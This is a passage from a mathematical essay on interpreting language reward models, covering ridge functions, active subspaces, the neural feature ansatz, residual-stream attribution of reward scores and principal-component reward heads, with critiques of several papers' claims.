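The queries have to range over the whole space. With $\ell = 400$ and $d = 4{,}096$, a typical query point has length of about 18,000, while a hidden state whose coordinates have variance 1 has length 64. The theorem assumes that the score is the same sum of ridge functions at all these distances. A transformer is unlikely to satisfy this, because its normalisation layers divide the hidden state by a measure of its size, so each direction's contribution depends on all the others. The training data also doesn't constrain the score at points so far from real hidden states.

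Interactions between features also cause problems. A product such as the earlier toy score $(x_1+x_2)\,x_3$ is a sum of ridge functions, because it equals a difference of two squares, but the squares violate the Lipschitz condition. A more realistic interaction levels off, as in $\tanh(u)\tanh(v)$. Its Fourier transform is a function of one frequency times a function of the other, so the mass spreads over the whole plane, and no finite sum of ridge functions equals it. The assumption therefore fails for behaviour an investigator would want to understand, such as a reward model giving credit for a confident tone only when the answer is correct.

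Nobody appears to have reported running the 2025 algorithm on a reward model or any other trained network. Its paper consists of theorems and proofs. The 2018 method has been run, but on networks with random weights. The usual practical tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's hidden states on real text but has no comparable guarantee.

Anyone who can feed arbitrary hidden states into a reward model can probably also differentiate it, and can then test the hypothesis with less computation. If the score is a sum of $n$ ridge functions with smooth responses, its Hessians at any collection of points span at most $n$ dimensions. Finding $n+1$ linearly independent Hessians at the hidden states of real responses would therefore rule out a sum of $n$ features. Symmetric $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrices form a space of 8.4 million dimensions, so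 the test can reject values of $n$ well above $d$. Rejecting 5,000 features would take at least 5,001 Hessians, or enough random projections of each to establish independence. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so the investigator would have to smooth the score first.

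## How well linear subspaces describe deep networks

Every network without skip connections is an exact ridge function of some dimension. Such a network multiplies its input by a first weight matrix $W_1$ and computes everything else from the result, so

$$f(x) = G(W_1x),$$

where $G$ contains the biases, the activation functions and all the later layers. Moving the input along a direction $v$ with $W_1v = 0$ changes nothing. The ridge subspace therefore lies inside the row space of $W_1$, and its dimension is at most the rank of $W_1$.

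This bound is useful only if the rank of $W_1$ is small. A randomly initialised matrix with at least as many rows as columns has full rank with probability 1, and training seldom drives singular values exactly to zero. For 4,096 inputs and a wider first layer, the bound is therefore normally 4,096. The bound is also uninformative for a transformer, because each block adds its input to its output. Later layers therefore receive $x$ itself as well as $W_1x$, and the two together have rank $d$ whatever the rank of $W_1$.

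Small singular values of $W_1$ are more common than zero ones, but they don't guarantee that $f$ changes little along the corresponding directions. By the chain rule, $\nabla f = W_1^\top\nabla G$, so the slope of $f$ along a unit vector $v$ is $\nabla G\cdot(W_1v)$. If $W_1v$ has length 0.01 and the later layers have a slope of 100 in that direction, the slope of $f$ is 1. The bound can also be far too high, because later layers may discard most of what the first layer passes on. Finding the directions that matter therefore requires gradients through the whole network.

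### Active directions inside image classifiers

An early attempt to count them is now mainly of historical interest. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, studied VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, on small photographs in ten classes. They cut the network after a chosen layer, treated the activations there as the input, and computed the gradient matrix for the remaining layers. The number of directions they needed fell as the cut moved deeper:

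| Cut after layer | Activations | Active directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 105 |
| 5 | 16,384 | 84 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 54 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 36 |

The paper calls these "active neurons", although each is a combination of all the neurons in its layer. It defines the counted directions as those that together hold 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues, but its formula applies the 95% to the square root of that sum, which amounts to about 90% of the sum itself. The counts seem to follow the formula, since a separate test found that even 50 directions at layer 7 left out 6%.

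The 36 dimensions, out of 16,384, should be compared with 9, the highest rank the gradient matrix could have if the layers after the cut were linear, however many activations there were. The limit is 9 because Cui and colleagues differentiated the training loss instead of the network's outputs. With ten classes, the gradient of this loss is a combination of the ten outputs' gradients, with weights that sum to zero. For a reward model, which has one output, the corresponding limit is 1. The loss also has almost no gradient on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so the matrix mostly describes difficult images.

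The compression experiment is stronger evidence because it measures prediction directly. Cui and colleagues cut the network at a chosen layer and replaced all the layers after the cut with a projection onto 50 active directions and a quadratic polynomial in those 50 coordinates. The original network classified 93.28% of test images correctly. Before retraining, accuracy fell by 0.63 percentage points with the cut at layer 7 and by 4.40 points with the cut at layer 5. Retraining all the remaining weights recovered all of the lost accuracy at layer 7 and more than half of it at layer 5. The smallest network, which also had sparse weights, needed about a twenty-fourth of the original storage and reached 90.40% accuracy.

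So the second part of this classifier was close to a function of 50 linear coordinates. The first seven layers, which are nonlinear, remained in place, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole classifier depends on 50 directions in pixel space.

The method worked less well on ResNet-110, a network with skip connections. The network's eigenvalues did not fall exponentially. Using 50 directions cut storage by a little over half, but accuracy dropped from 93.78% to between 89.56% and 90.48% even after retraining. Cui and colleagues suggest that the skip connections are responsible. A layer that computes $x + F(x)$ has derivative $I + \nabla F(x)$, and adding the identity makes a low-rank derivative less likely. Transformers have skip connections throughout, so ResNet-110 is probably the better guide to a language reward model.

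### The neural feature ansatz

If training itself arranged the weights according to the gradient matrix, an investigator could read the active subspace from the weights without any data. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that this is roughly what happens. Let $h_i(x)$ be the input to layer $i$, $W_i$ the layer's weights and $f_i$ the part of the network from that layer on. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is a relation adopted as a working assumption) states that after training

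$$W_i^\top W_i \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{p=1}^n \nabla f_i\big(h_i(x_p)\big)\,\nabla f_i\big(h_i(x_p)\big)^\top .$$

The right-hand side is the gradient matrix $C$ for the inputs to layer $i$, averaged over the training data. The left-hand side is the weights' Gram matrix, whose top eigenvectors are the directions the layer amplifies most. According to the ansatz, the layer amplifies each direction in proportion to how much that direction affects the output.

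The original evidence comes from fully connected networks that are small by current standards. On $96\times96$ colour images of faces (27,648 inputs), the correlation between the two matrices at the first layer was 0.993 for five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for necktie, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlation was above 0.85. In these runs, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing the Gram matrices, which removes random structure that training did not produce.

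The gradient matrix can also show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy, but most of the weight in its gradient matrix was on the pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. An investigator would want to catch this kind of mistake in a reward model, and here the diagonal of the matrix was enough to show what to test.

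A high correlation between two matrices is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest entries dominate it, so it says little about faint directions. For example, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

have a correlation of 0.995, although the second has lost a direction completely. Nor does the ansatz imply that $C$ has low rank. Two matrices can be proportional and both have full rank.

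### Where the ansatz holds and where it fails

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of the ansatz for linear networks, $f(x) = W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x$. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and an initialisation in which adjacent layers are balanced, meaning that $W_lW_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$. Gradient flow preserves this balance. With two layers, substituting $W_1W_1^\top$ for $W_2^\top W_2$ gives

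$$C = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2W_1 = W_1^\top\big(W_1W_1^\top\big)W_1 = \big(W_1^\top W_1\big)^2 .$$

Each further layer contributes another factor, so that

$$W_1^\top W_1 = C^{1/L}.$$

The original paper's plain proportionality therefore needs a correction that depends on depth. $W_1^\top W_1$ and $C$ have the same eigenvectors and rank, but the eigenvalues of $W_1^\top W_1$ are closer together. In a network with five layers, two eigenvalues of $C$ that differ by a factor of 1,024 correspond to eigenvalues of $W_1^\top W_1$ that differ by a factor of 4. The eigenvalues of $W_1^\top W_1$ can therefore decline gently even when the importance of directions drops sharply.

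If the layers start unbalanced, they stay unbalanced under plain gradient flow. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, removes the imbalance at an exponential rate, so the relation holds in the limit. At time $t$, the gap between the two sides of the relation is at most a constant times $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. In experiments with stochastic gradient descent, Tansley and colleagues also found that deeper networks took longer to align.

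For a score, the linear theorem has little content. A linear network with one output has the same gradient everywhere, so $C$ has rank 1 from the start, and exact balance forces every weight matrix to have rank 1 as well. The interesting case for a reward model is a nonlinear network, and there Tansley and colleagues found a counterexample with only two inputs:

$$f(x) = [x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. A network with two ReLU units computes this function exactly with $W_1 = I$, so $W_1^\top W_1 = I$. Suppose the inputs are equally likely to fall in each quadrant. Each partial derivative is 1 half of the time, and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so

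$$C = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac14\\[2pt] \tfrac14 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\tfrac34$ along $(1,1)$ and $\tfrac14$ along $(1,-1)$. Raising $C$ to a positive power never makes these eigenvalues equal, so no power of $C$ is proportional to the identity. Apart from rescaling the units, this is the only way for a two-unit network without biases to compute $f$, so the failure isn't the result of poor training.

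The Pearson correlation between the entries of these two matrices is exactly 1. Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to every entry, and $C$ is a quarter of the identity with a quarter added to each entry. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this measure, which would show perfect agreement here even though the ansatz is false. Cosine similarity, which Tansley and colleagues used, is 0.89 here. In one of their five-layer examples it was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards, so a trained network's similarity score means little without the untrained network's score.

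Adding a third hidden unit with input weights $(1,1)$ and output weight zero leaves the function unchanged but makes $W_1^\top W_1$ equal to $4C$, so the ansatz then holds exactly. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

An accurate fit also doesn't guarantee the right gradient matrix. Tansley and colleagues approximate $\tfrac1n\cos(n^2x_1) + x_2$ by $x_2$ alone. The error is at most $1/n$, but the two gradient matrices differ more as $n$ grows, for the same reason as in the ripple example. A reward model that predicts human choices well could therefore have an active subspace very different from that of the judgements it imitates.

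In their most relevant experiment, Tansley and colleagues used nonlinear networks and examined only the rank. The target functions had 20 inputs, distributed uniformly on a cube, and depended on five directions. The researchers trained ReLU networks with two to five layers and 64 units per layer, using weight decay. At every depth, the singular values of $W_1$ showed the five-dimensional structure, more clearly with 8,192 training points than with 2,048.

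Experiments on synthetic targets are good evidence that networks can discover a small subspace when the target has one. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett also showed that extra linear layers and weight decay push a network towards functions with this structure. But the experimenters built the structure into the synthetic targets, so those experiments can't establish whether human preferences have it in any coordinates a reward model uses.

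### Recovering the subspace before the fit is good

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that the gradients of a kernel ridge regression model can be useful even when the model fits poorly. This result is relevant to the option of fitting a model to a log of scores and differentiating it. Kernel ridge regression predicts the output at a new input as a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The similarity measure is fixed in advance, so the model has no layers that could learn features.

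When the target is a polynomial of degree $p^*$ in $r$ linear combinations of $d$ inputs, predicting it accurately with this method takes on the order of $d^{p^*}$ examples. To find the $r$ directions, however, it is enough to learn a lower-degree part of the polynomial that varies along all of them. If degree $p$ is enough, the leading eigenvectors of the fitted model's gradient matrix converge to the true subspace with $d^{p+\delta}$ examples, for any fixed $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

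One of their test functions shows how large the difference can be. With $z = u\cdot x$ for a unit vector $u$, it is

$$f(x) = z + \frac{z^4 - 6z^2 + 3}{\sqrt{24}} .$$

If $z$ is standard normal, the two terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The first term alone is enough to identify $u$, so $p = 1$, while $p^* = 4$. At $d = 4{,}096$ and $\delta = \tfrac12$, $d^{p+\delta}$ is about 262,000 and $d^{p^*}$ is about $2.8\times10^{14}$. These growth rates omit constants, so neither is a reliable estimate of the required sample size. In theory, with a sample size on the smaller scale, the model learns only the linear term and misses half the variance, but its gradients still point along $u$.

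Features that matter only in combination take many more examples to learn. The other test function, $z_1z_2 + \tfrac12(z_1^2-1)(z_2^2-1)$, has no linear part, so $p = 2$, and $d^{2.5}$ is about a billion examples. Suppose a score rose steadily with length, and also rose with a confident tone in correct answers but fell with it in wrong ones. With a few hundred thousand examples, the theorem would give grounds to expect recovery of the length direction, but none for the tone and correctness directions.

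The assumptions are restrictive. The inputs must be independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the noise must be Gaussian, and the degree and the number of directions must stay fixed as $d$ grows. No single coordinate may account for too much of the subspace, because a coordinate that is always $\pm1$ has a constant square, so a quadratic effect of that coordinate alone could not be detected in the data. This condition is nearly the opposite of the sparsity that Fornasier and colleagues rely on.

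In experiments with 100 inputs, Zhu and colleagues found that the estimated subspace came close to the true one while the test error was still fairly large. They also tried Gaussian inputs and directions concentrated on about four coordinates, and they suggest from the results that recovery works more widely than the theorem guarantees. Neither the theorem nor these experiments cover hidden states, because their coordinates are correlated and continuous.

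Zhu and colleagues also show how the estimate can improve the fit. The recursive feature machine, introduced by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, rescales the inputs with the gradient matrix and refits the kernel. Zhu and colleagues prove that the first rescaling stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged. In the experiments, five rounds substantially reduced both the subspace error and the prediction error.

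### Functions that no small subspace fits

All these results concern targets that do have a small linear subspace. The earlier example $f(x) = \|x\|^2$ has none, although it depends only on the length of $x$. With standard normal inputs, its gradient is $2x$, so

$$C = 4\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = 4I.$$

Every direction is equally important. If we keep any $k$ of the $d$ coordinates, the best prediction is the sum of their squares plus $d-k$, which explains a fraction $k/d$ of the variance. With 4,096 inputs, explaining 90% of the variance takes 3,687 directions.

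Dependence on context leads to a different kind of failure. Imagine a reward model that applies a different criterion to each of 100 kinds of prompt. In context $c$ the score is $a_c\cdot x$, where the vectors $a_1,\dots,a_{100}$ are orthonormal, and all contexts are equally common. Within any one context, the score depends on one direction. Over all contexts,

$$C = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c=1}^{100} a_ca_c^\top,$$

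which has 100 eigenvalues equal to $\tfrac1{100}$. If some contexts shared a direction, the dimension would be lower, so 100 is the maximum. For standard normal $x$, an investigator who knows the context and keeps ten of these directions for use everywhere explains 10% of the variance.

The context matters even more. Without it, the best prediction from all 100 coordinates is their average, which explains only 1% of the variance. But if the contexts form distinct clusters, as in the earlier two-cluster example, the gradient matrix $C$ can capture every criterion and still miss the directions that separate the clusters, which are needed to choose between the criteria.

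The reference distribution can also make such a score look simpler than it is. If five contexts made up 90% of the sampled prompts, five directions would account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues. The investigator would see a sharp drop after the fifth eigenvalue and report a five-dimensional active subspace. That subspace would be worthless in the other 95 contexts. Even if all 100 contexts were equally common, a random sample of 200 gradients would miss about 13 of them.

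### Gradients of ReLU networks

ReLU networks have this structure on a very fine scale. Each unit is either on, in which case it passes its input through, or off, in which case it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. The input space therefore divides into regions with one gradient each. For $[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+$, the regions are the four quadrants and the gradients are $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. In general,

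$$C = \sum_r p_r\, g_rg_r^\top,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability that an input falls in region $r$ and $g_r$ is the gradient there.

If "local" means within a region, every ReLU network with a single output thus has local dimension at most 1. This holds even for a network that closely approximates $\|x\|^2$, so a low local dimension in this sense isn't evidence of simplicity. A claim about local dimension is informative only for neighbourhoods large enough to contain many regions.

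The kinks between regions cause little trouble in themselves. If the inputs have a probability density, a sampled input almost never lies exactly on a boundary, and Tansley and colleagues see no practical problem with them. Cui and colleagues used sub-gradients, which give the gradient a value at a kink, and their error bound requires only that the function's slope is bounded.

Units that are off at most inputs are a bigger problem. For example, with standard normal inputs, the unit $[a\cdot x - 3]_+$ is on with probability 0.00135, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. If 1,000 gradients are sampled, there is about a 26% chance that none of them provides any information about $a$. Smooth activations change this only slightly. GELU, the activation used in GPT-2, differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17, and a unit far below its threshold still has almost no gradient.

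Gradients within a region can also differ from the trend over a longer distance, because a network can approximate a smooth curve with a jagged one. The same smoothing used for ripples addresses this.

### Local subspaces and nonlinear coordinates

When one subspace is not enough, Romor and colleagues propose using a separate one in each region of the input space. They form the regions by clustering the inputs, using a distance that gives more weight to directions with large eigenvalues in the global gradient matrix. As a result, the boundaries tend to cut across the directions along which the function changes most.

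The simplest test function is $x_1^4 - x_2^4$ on the unit square. One global direction explained 78% of the variance, and one direction in each of three clusters explained about 97%. Using two directions in the middle cluster raised this to 100%, but the function has only two inputs, so the method did not reduce the dimension in that cluster. For $\cos(\|x\|^2)$, which has no preferred direction, clusters based on ordinary distance worked best on average. Each cluster is then small enough for a linear coordinate to approximate the distance from the origin, but the number of clusters needed could be enormous in high dimensions.

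A third test, which resembles the 100-context example, uses a function of six inputs that is a sum of one to four squares, depending on the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Romor and colleagues estimated the local dimension around each point from nearby gradients, then trained a classifier to predict it from the inputs. With 100 training points, the classifier was right for more than 80% of 1,000 test points. The definition they use requires each neighbourhood to have at least as many points as there are inputs, which is six here but 4,096 for hidden states.

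If the contexts are known in advance, local subspaces need no more gradients than a global one. Constantine and Gleich's rule of thumb gives 17 to 83 gradients for one direction among 4,096 inputs. For 100 contexts with one direction each, the total is about 1,700 to 8,300, the same as for a single 100-dimensional subspace. Local subspaces are harder to interpret, however, because the investigator has to explain 100 lists of directions and a rule for assigning inputs to them, instead of a single list. A direction that tracks politeness in one context may track something else in another. Changes in the score between contexts also depend on the assignment rule, which no local subspace describes.

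Bilionis and Tripathy (2019), in *Deep Active Subspaces*, keep one linear subspace and make the profile more flexible. Their model is $g(W^\top x)$, where $W$ has $k$ orthonormal columns and $g$ is a deep network. They obtain $W$ by applying the Gram-Schmidt procedure to an unconstrained matrix. Because this procedure is differentiable, gradient descent can train $W$ and $g$ together on inputs and outputs, without gradients of the original function. An investigator could fit such a model to a reward model's scores for several values of $k$ and compare the errors on new inputs. The investigator could still inspect and remove the resulting subspace, but it would do no better than any other linear subspace on $\|x\|^2$.

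Nonlinear methods replace $Ax$ with a learned function $\phi(x)$, so that $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$. Romor and colleagues list kernel-based active subspaces, nonlinear level-set learning and active manifolds as the most promising of these methods. Choosing $\phi(x) = \|x\|^2$ reduces the squared norm to one coordinate, but any other function can also be reduced to one coordinate by choosing $\phi = f$ and letting $g$ be the identity. The number of nonlinear coordinates is therefore meaningful only if the investigator restricts $\phi$.

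The limit also determines how much is left to interpret. A linear coordinate is a vector, which an investigator can compare with other vectors by angle or project out of a hidden state. If $\phi$ is a deep network, finding it replaces one unexplained network with another. Quadratic coordinates of the form $x^\top Qx$ lie in between. The eigenvectors of $Q$ are directions and its eigenvalues are their weights, so $\|x\|^2$, for which $Q = I$, is easy to describe. But for 4,096 inputs, $Q$ has 8.4 million free entries, and unless most of its eigenvalues are close to zero, the investigator still has thousands of directions to interpret.

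## Directions read from the reward head and hidden states

A language reward model comes with a learned nonlinear map $\phi$ already in place. The layers below the reward head turn the prompt and response into the last hidden state $h$, and the head computes

$$r = w_r\cdot h + b,$$

where $w_r$ is the head's weight vector and $b$ is a constant. As a function of $h$, the score is exactly a ridge function with $k = 1$. The ridge direction is $w_r/\|w_r\|$ and the profile is the straight line $g(t) = \|w_r\|\,t + b$. The gradient is $w_r$ everywhere, so the gradient matrix is $w_rw_r^\top$ and has one non-zero eigenvalue. Anyone with the weights can look the direction up without a single query.

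We learn little about the text from this, because any function can be reduced to one direction if we can choose nonlinear coordinates freely. All the difficulty lies in how the network computes $h$.

It also matters exactly where one takes $h$. Llama models apply a normalisation step just before the head, which divides the vector by its root mean square and rescales each coordinate. If $u$ is the vector before this step and $w$ is $w_r$ with the rescaling folded in, then

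$$r = \sqrt d\;\frac{w\cdot u}{\|u\|} + b.$$

The score is a one-direction ridge function of the normalised state, but not of the state $u$ before normalisation, because it also depends on the length of $u$. For example, with $w = (1,0)$, the vectors $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$ both have $w\cdot u = 3$, but $w\cdot u/\|u\|$ is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

The last hidden state contains much more information than the score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) froze several open reward models and trained linear classifiers on $h$ to recognise six properties of a response. For harmlessness, which had two classes, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%. Some other results are harder to interpret. Five models from three families all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if each classifier always predicted the more common label.

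A successful classifier shows only that the hidden state $h$ contains the information the classifier was trained to predict. If the classifier relies on a direction orthogonal to the reward head's weight vector $w_r$, moving $h$ along that direction changes the classifier's output but not the reward score.

### Following the score back through the layers

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, uses $w_r$ to trace the score back through the network. Each transformer block contains an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The final vector is therefore the token embedding $e$ plus the attention outputs $a_\ell$ and the MLP outputs $m_\ell$ of all $L$ blocks. Because the head is linear,

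$$r = w_r\cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(w_r\cdot a_\ell + w_r\cdot m_\ell\big) + b.$$

For a model with 32 blocks, this splits the score into 65 contributions and a constant. For any one response, the final normalisation divides every term by the same number, so the sum stays exact if each term includes that division. But the number depends on all the components, so changing one component's output changes every term.

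Nadaf applied this to two open reward models built on eight-billion-parameter Llama models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. In both, the largest contributions came mostly from the end of the network. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 preference pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In one Skywork pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 to the difference in score. These figures show how the score difference divides among components, but when Nadaf replaced components one at a time, the size of a component's contribution did not predict the effect of replacing it.

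The library can also project the residual stream onto $w_r$ after each block, which gives a running total of the contributions. Nadaf computed this total for the preferred and the rejected response in each pair and recorded the depth at which the difference between them first reached half its final size. Depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and the table gives means and standard deviations over pairs.

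| Quality | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the difference typically appears only in the last three or four blocks. Nadaf takes this as a sign that a single mechanism assembles the preference near the output. But the projection can only detect a preference that already lies along $w_r$. If block 15 stored the preference along an orthogonal direction and block 30 copied it onto $w_r$, the projected difference would stay at zero until block 30, even though the network had computed the preference by block 15.

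Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's lower and more variable depths to its architecture, which has several objectives. ArmoRM's small final differences could also explain them. The measure records the first time the difference reaches half of its final value, so when the final value is tiny, a small fluctuation in an early block can be enough. ArmoRM's four mean depths have the same order as its four final differences, from correctness (depth 0.64, difference 0.02) up to safety (0.78 and 0.10). Four points can't settle the question, but Skywork, whose differences are much larger, shows no such pattern. The intermediate projections also leave out the final normalisation, although Nadaf reports that including it changes the depths little.

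Nadaf estimated a direction for each of six concepts from contrasting pairs of responses and measured its cosine with Skywork's $w_r$. The cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.016, so none of these is a chance result. However, confidence (0.261) and hedging both had positive cosines, although they are near opposites. The estimated directions probably share some component unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

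Nadaf also added multiples of each concept direction to the residual stream, and Skywork's score rose almost linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine. With a linear head, the slope is exactly proportional to the cosine when vectors of equal length are added just before the head, so the slopes add little information beyond the cosines.

### A direction that changes with the prompt

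ArmoRM has no single $w_r$. Its final linear layer is a matrix with 19 rows, one for each objective, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and a second network looks at the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 weights that sum to one. If $a_j$ is the row for objective $j$, with a fixed linear correction folded in, and $\gamma_j(p)$ is its weight for a prompt with hidden state $p$, then

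$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{19}\gamma_j(p)\,(a_j\cdot h) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{19}\gamma_j(p)\,a_j\Big)\cdot h.$$

The vector in brackets is the reward direction for that prompt. Any two responses to the same prompt are compared along this direction, which generally differs between prompts. These directions all lie in the span of the 19 rows, so the gradient matrix with respect to $h$ has rank at most 19. This bound does not include the reward's dependence on $p$, which is nonlinear.

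Suppose there are only two objectives, usefulness with $a_1 = (1,0)$ and safety with $a_2 = (0,1)$. A programming question gets weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ and a question about poisons gets $(0.1, 0.9)$. A useful response with $h = (3,0)$ and a safe one with $h = (0,2)$ then score 2.7 and 0.2 on the programming question, and 0.3 and 1.8 on the poisons question. The average direction $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives them 1.5 and 1.0 on both questions, so it ranks them incorrectly on the poisons question. Nadaf's library uses this kind of average by default for ArmoRM, so the ArmoRM depths in the table describe a direction that the model may not use for any prompt. The library also provides the 19 rows separately.

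The rows have names because ArmoRM's developers fitted each one to ratings of a named quality. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), they started from a Llama reward model trained on comparisons, froze it, saved its hidden states and fitted the rows by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. Each named row is still only a regression direction, so if helpful responses in the training data also tend to be long, the helpfulness row can partly measure length.

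### Principal components of preference data

Ratings of 19 separate qualities are expensive to collect. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for directions using only ordinary comparisons. Their Decomposed Reward Models take four steps:

1. For each pair, subtract the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, $z_i = h_i^{c} - h_i^{r}$.
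2. Compute the covariance matrix of these differences and its eigenvectors $q_1, q_2, \dots$, in order of decreasing variance.
3. Treat each eigenvector as a reward head with score $q_j\cdot h$. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so both $q_j$ and $-q_j$ are candidates.
4. For a new user or quality, compute the loss of each head on a few labelled pairs and combine the heads with weights proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}}$.

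The combined head $\sum_j k_jq_j$ is again a single vector, so each user's score has one ridge direction in $h$. The method's flexibility comes from choosing a different direction for each user.

Luo and colleagues motivate step 2 by arguing that preference learning approximately finds an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The argument doesn't hold up. For small $t$, $\log\sigma(t) \approx -\log 2 + t/2 - t^2/8$, so the average log-likelihood of a head $w$ is about

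$$-\log 2 + \tfrac12\,w\cdot\mathbb{E}[z] - \tfrac18\,w^\top\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]\,w.$$

The preference signal is in the middle term, the average difference between chosen and rejected states. Luo and colleagues assume that the differences have mean zero, which removes this term. The rest of the objective penalises variance, so among heads of unit length the best one would lie along the direction of *least* variance. This is hard to see in their derivation because they leave the constant $c$ in the Taylor expansion unspecified. Its value is $-\tfrac14$, and with a negative $c$ their final equation has no non-zero solution. The support for the method therefore comes from its test results.

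They used about 550,000 comparisons. Gemma-2B, a small reward model, has 2,048-dimensional hidden states, which give 2,048 eigenvectors. They tested the 100 with the largest variance. The first had the best overall accuracy, 73.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for a head trained in the usual way on the same data. Other eigenvectors did much better on particular qualities. For example, the tenth chose the more humorous response 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the trained head.

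Picking the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates its measured accuracy. With a little over 80 test pairs per quality, the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would be expected to reach about 64%. That is too low to explain the humour result, so the humour direction is real, but a difference as small as 73.5% versus 73.3% is not meaningful.

To test the combined heads, Luo and colleagues gave the method 15 labelled pairs per category on RewardBench and five per quality on RPR, a benchmark of preferences under different stated criteria. They used 100 heads and, for comparison, applied the same procedure to 100 random heads. The table gives accuracies as percentages and shows the better result where they tried two kinds of random head.

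| Source of hidden states | Benchmark | Trained head | Random heads, combined | Principal components, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B language model | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
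| Gemma-2-9B language model | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

The random heads are the informative comparison, because the trained head never sees the labelled pairs. For the Gemma-2B reward model, random heads account for about two thirds of the improvement on RewardBench and nearly three quarters on RPR. Most of the gain there came from adapting to each quality, and the principal components supplied the rest. They helped more with the other two models. (For the Gemma-2-9B language model, the text of the paper claims gains of 7.8% and 26% over the trained head, but those percentages match the random heads in its own results.)

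Most of the strong individual heads came before the fortieth of the 2,048 directions, and combining more than 100 heads brought no further improvement, which suggests that about 5% of the directions were useful. But the weighting rule may have caused this plateau. Under the published formula, a perfect head with a loss of 0 gets only twice the weight of a useless head with a loss of $\log 2$, so a thousand additional useless heads would outweigh the good ones. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the last directions contain noise or fine distinctions.

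Besides, as the earlier two-coordinate example showed, high variance along a direction doesn't mean that the score depends on it. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of $h$ along its own principal direction $q_j$, the variance of a score with head $w_r$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_r\cdot q_j)^2.$$

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance alone, so it places a direction with variance 100 and weight 0 above one with variance 1 and weight 3, even though the first adds $100\times0^2 = 0$ to the variance of the score and the second adds $1\times3^2 = 9$.

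The first eigenvector probably did so well for the two reward models because of how they were trained. The preference loss pushes chosen and rejected responses apart along $w_r$, which increases the variance of the differences in that direction. In a model without this training, there is less reason to expect high-variance directions to track preference. The procedure still beat the trained head on the Gemma-2-9B language model, so these directions evidently track preference to some extent there too.

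### Scores built from sparse features

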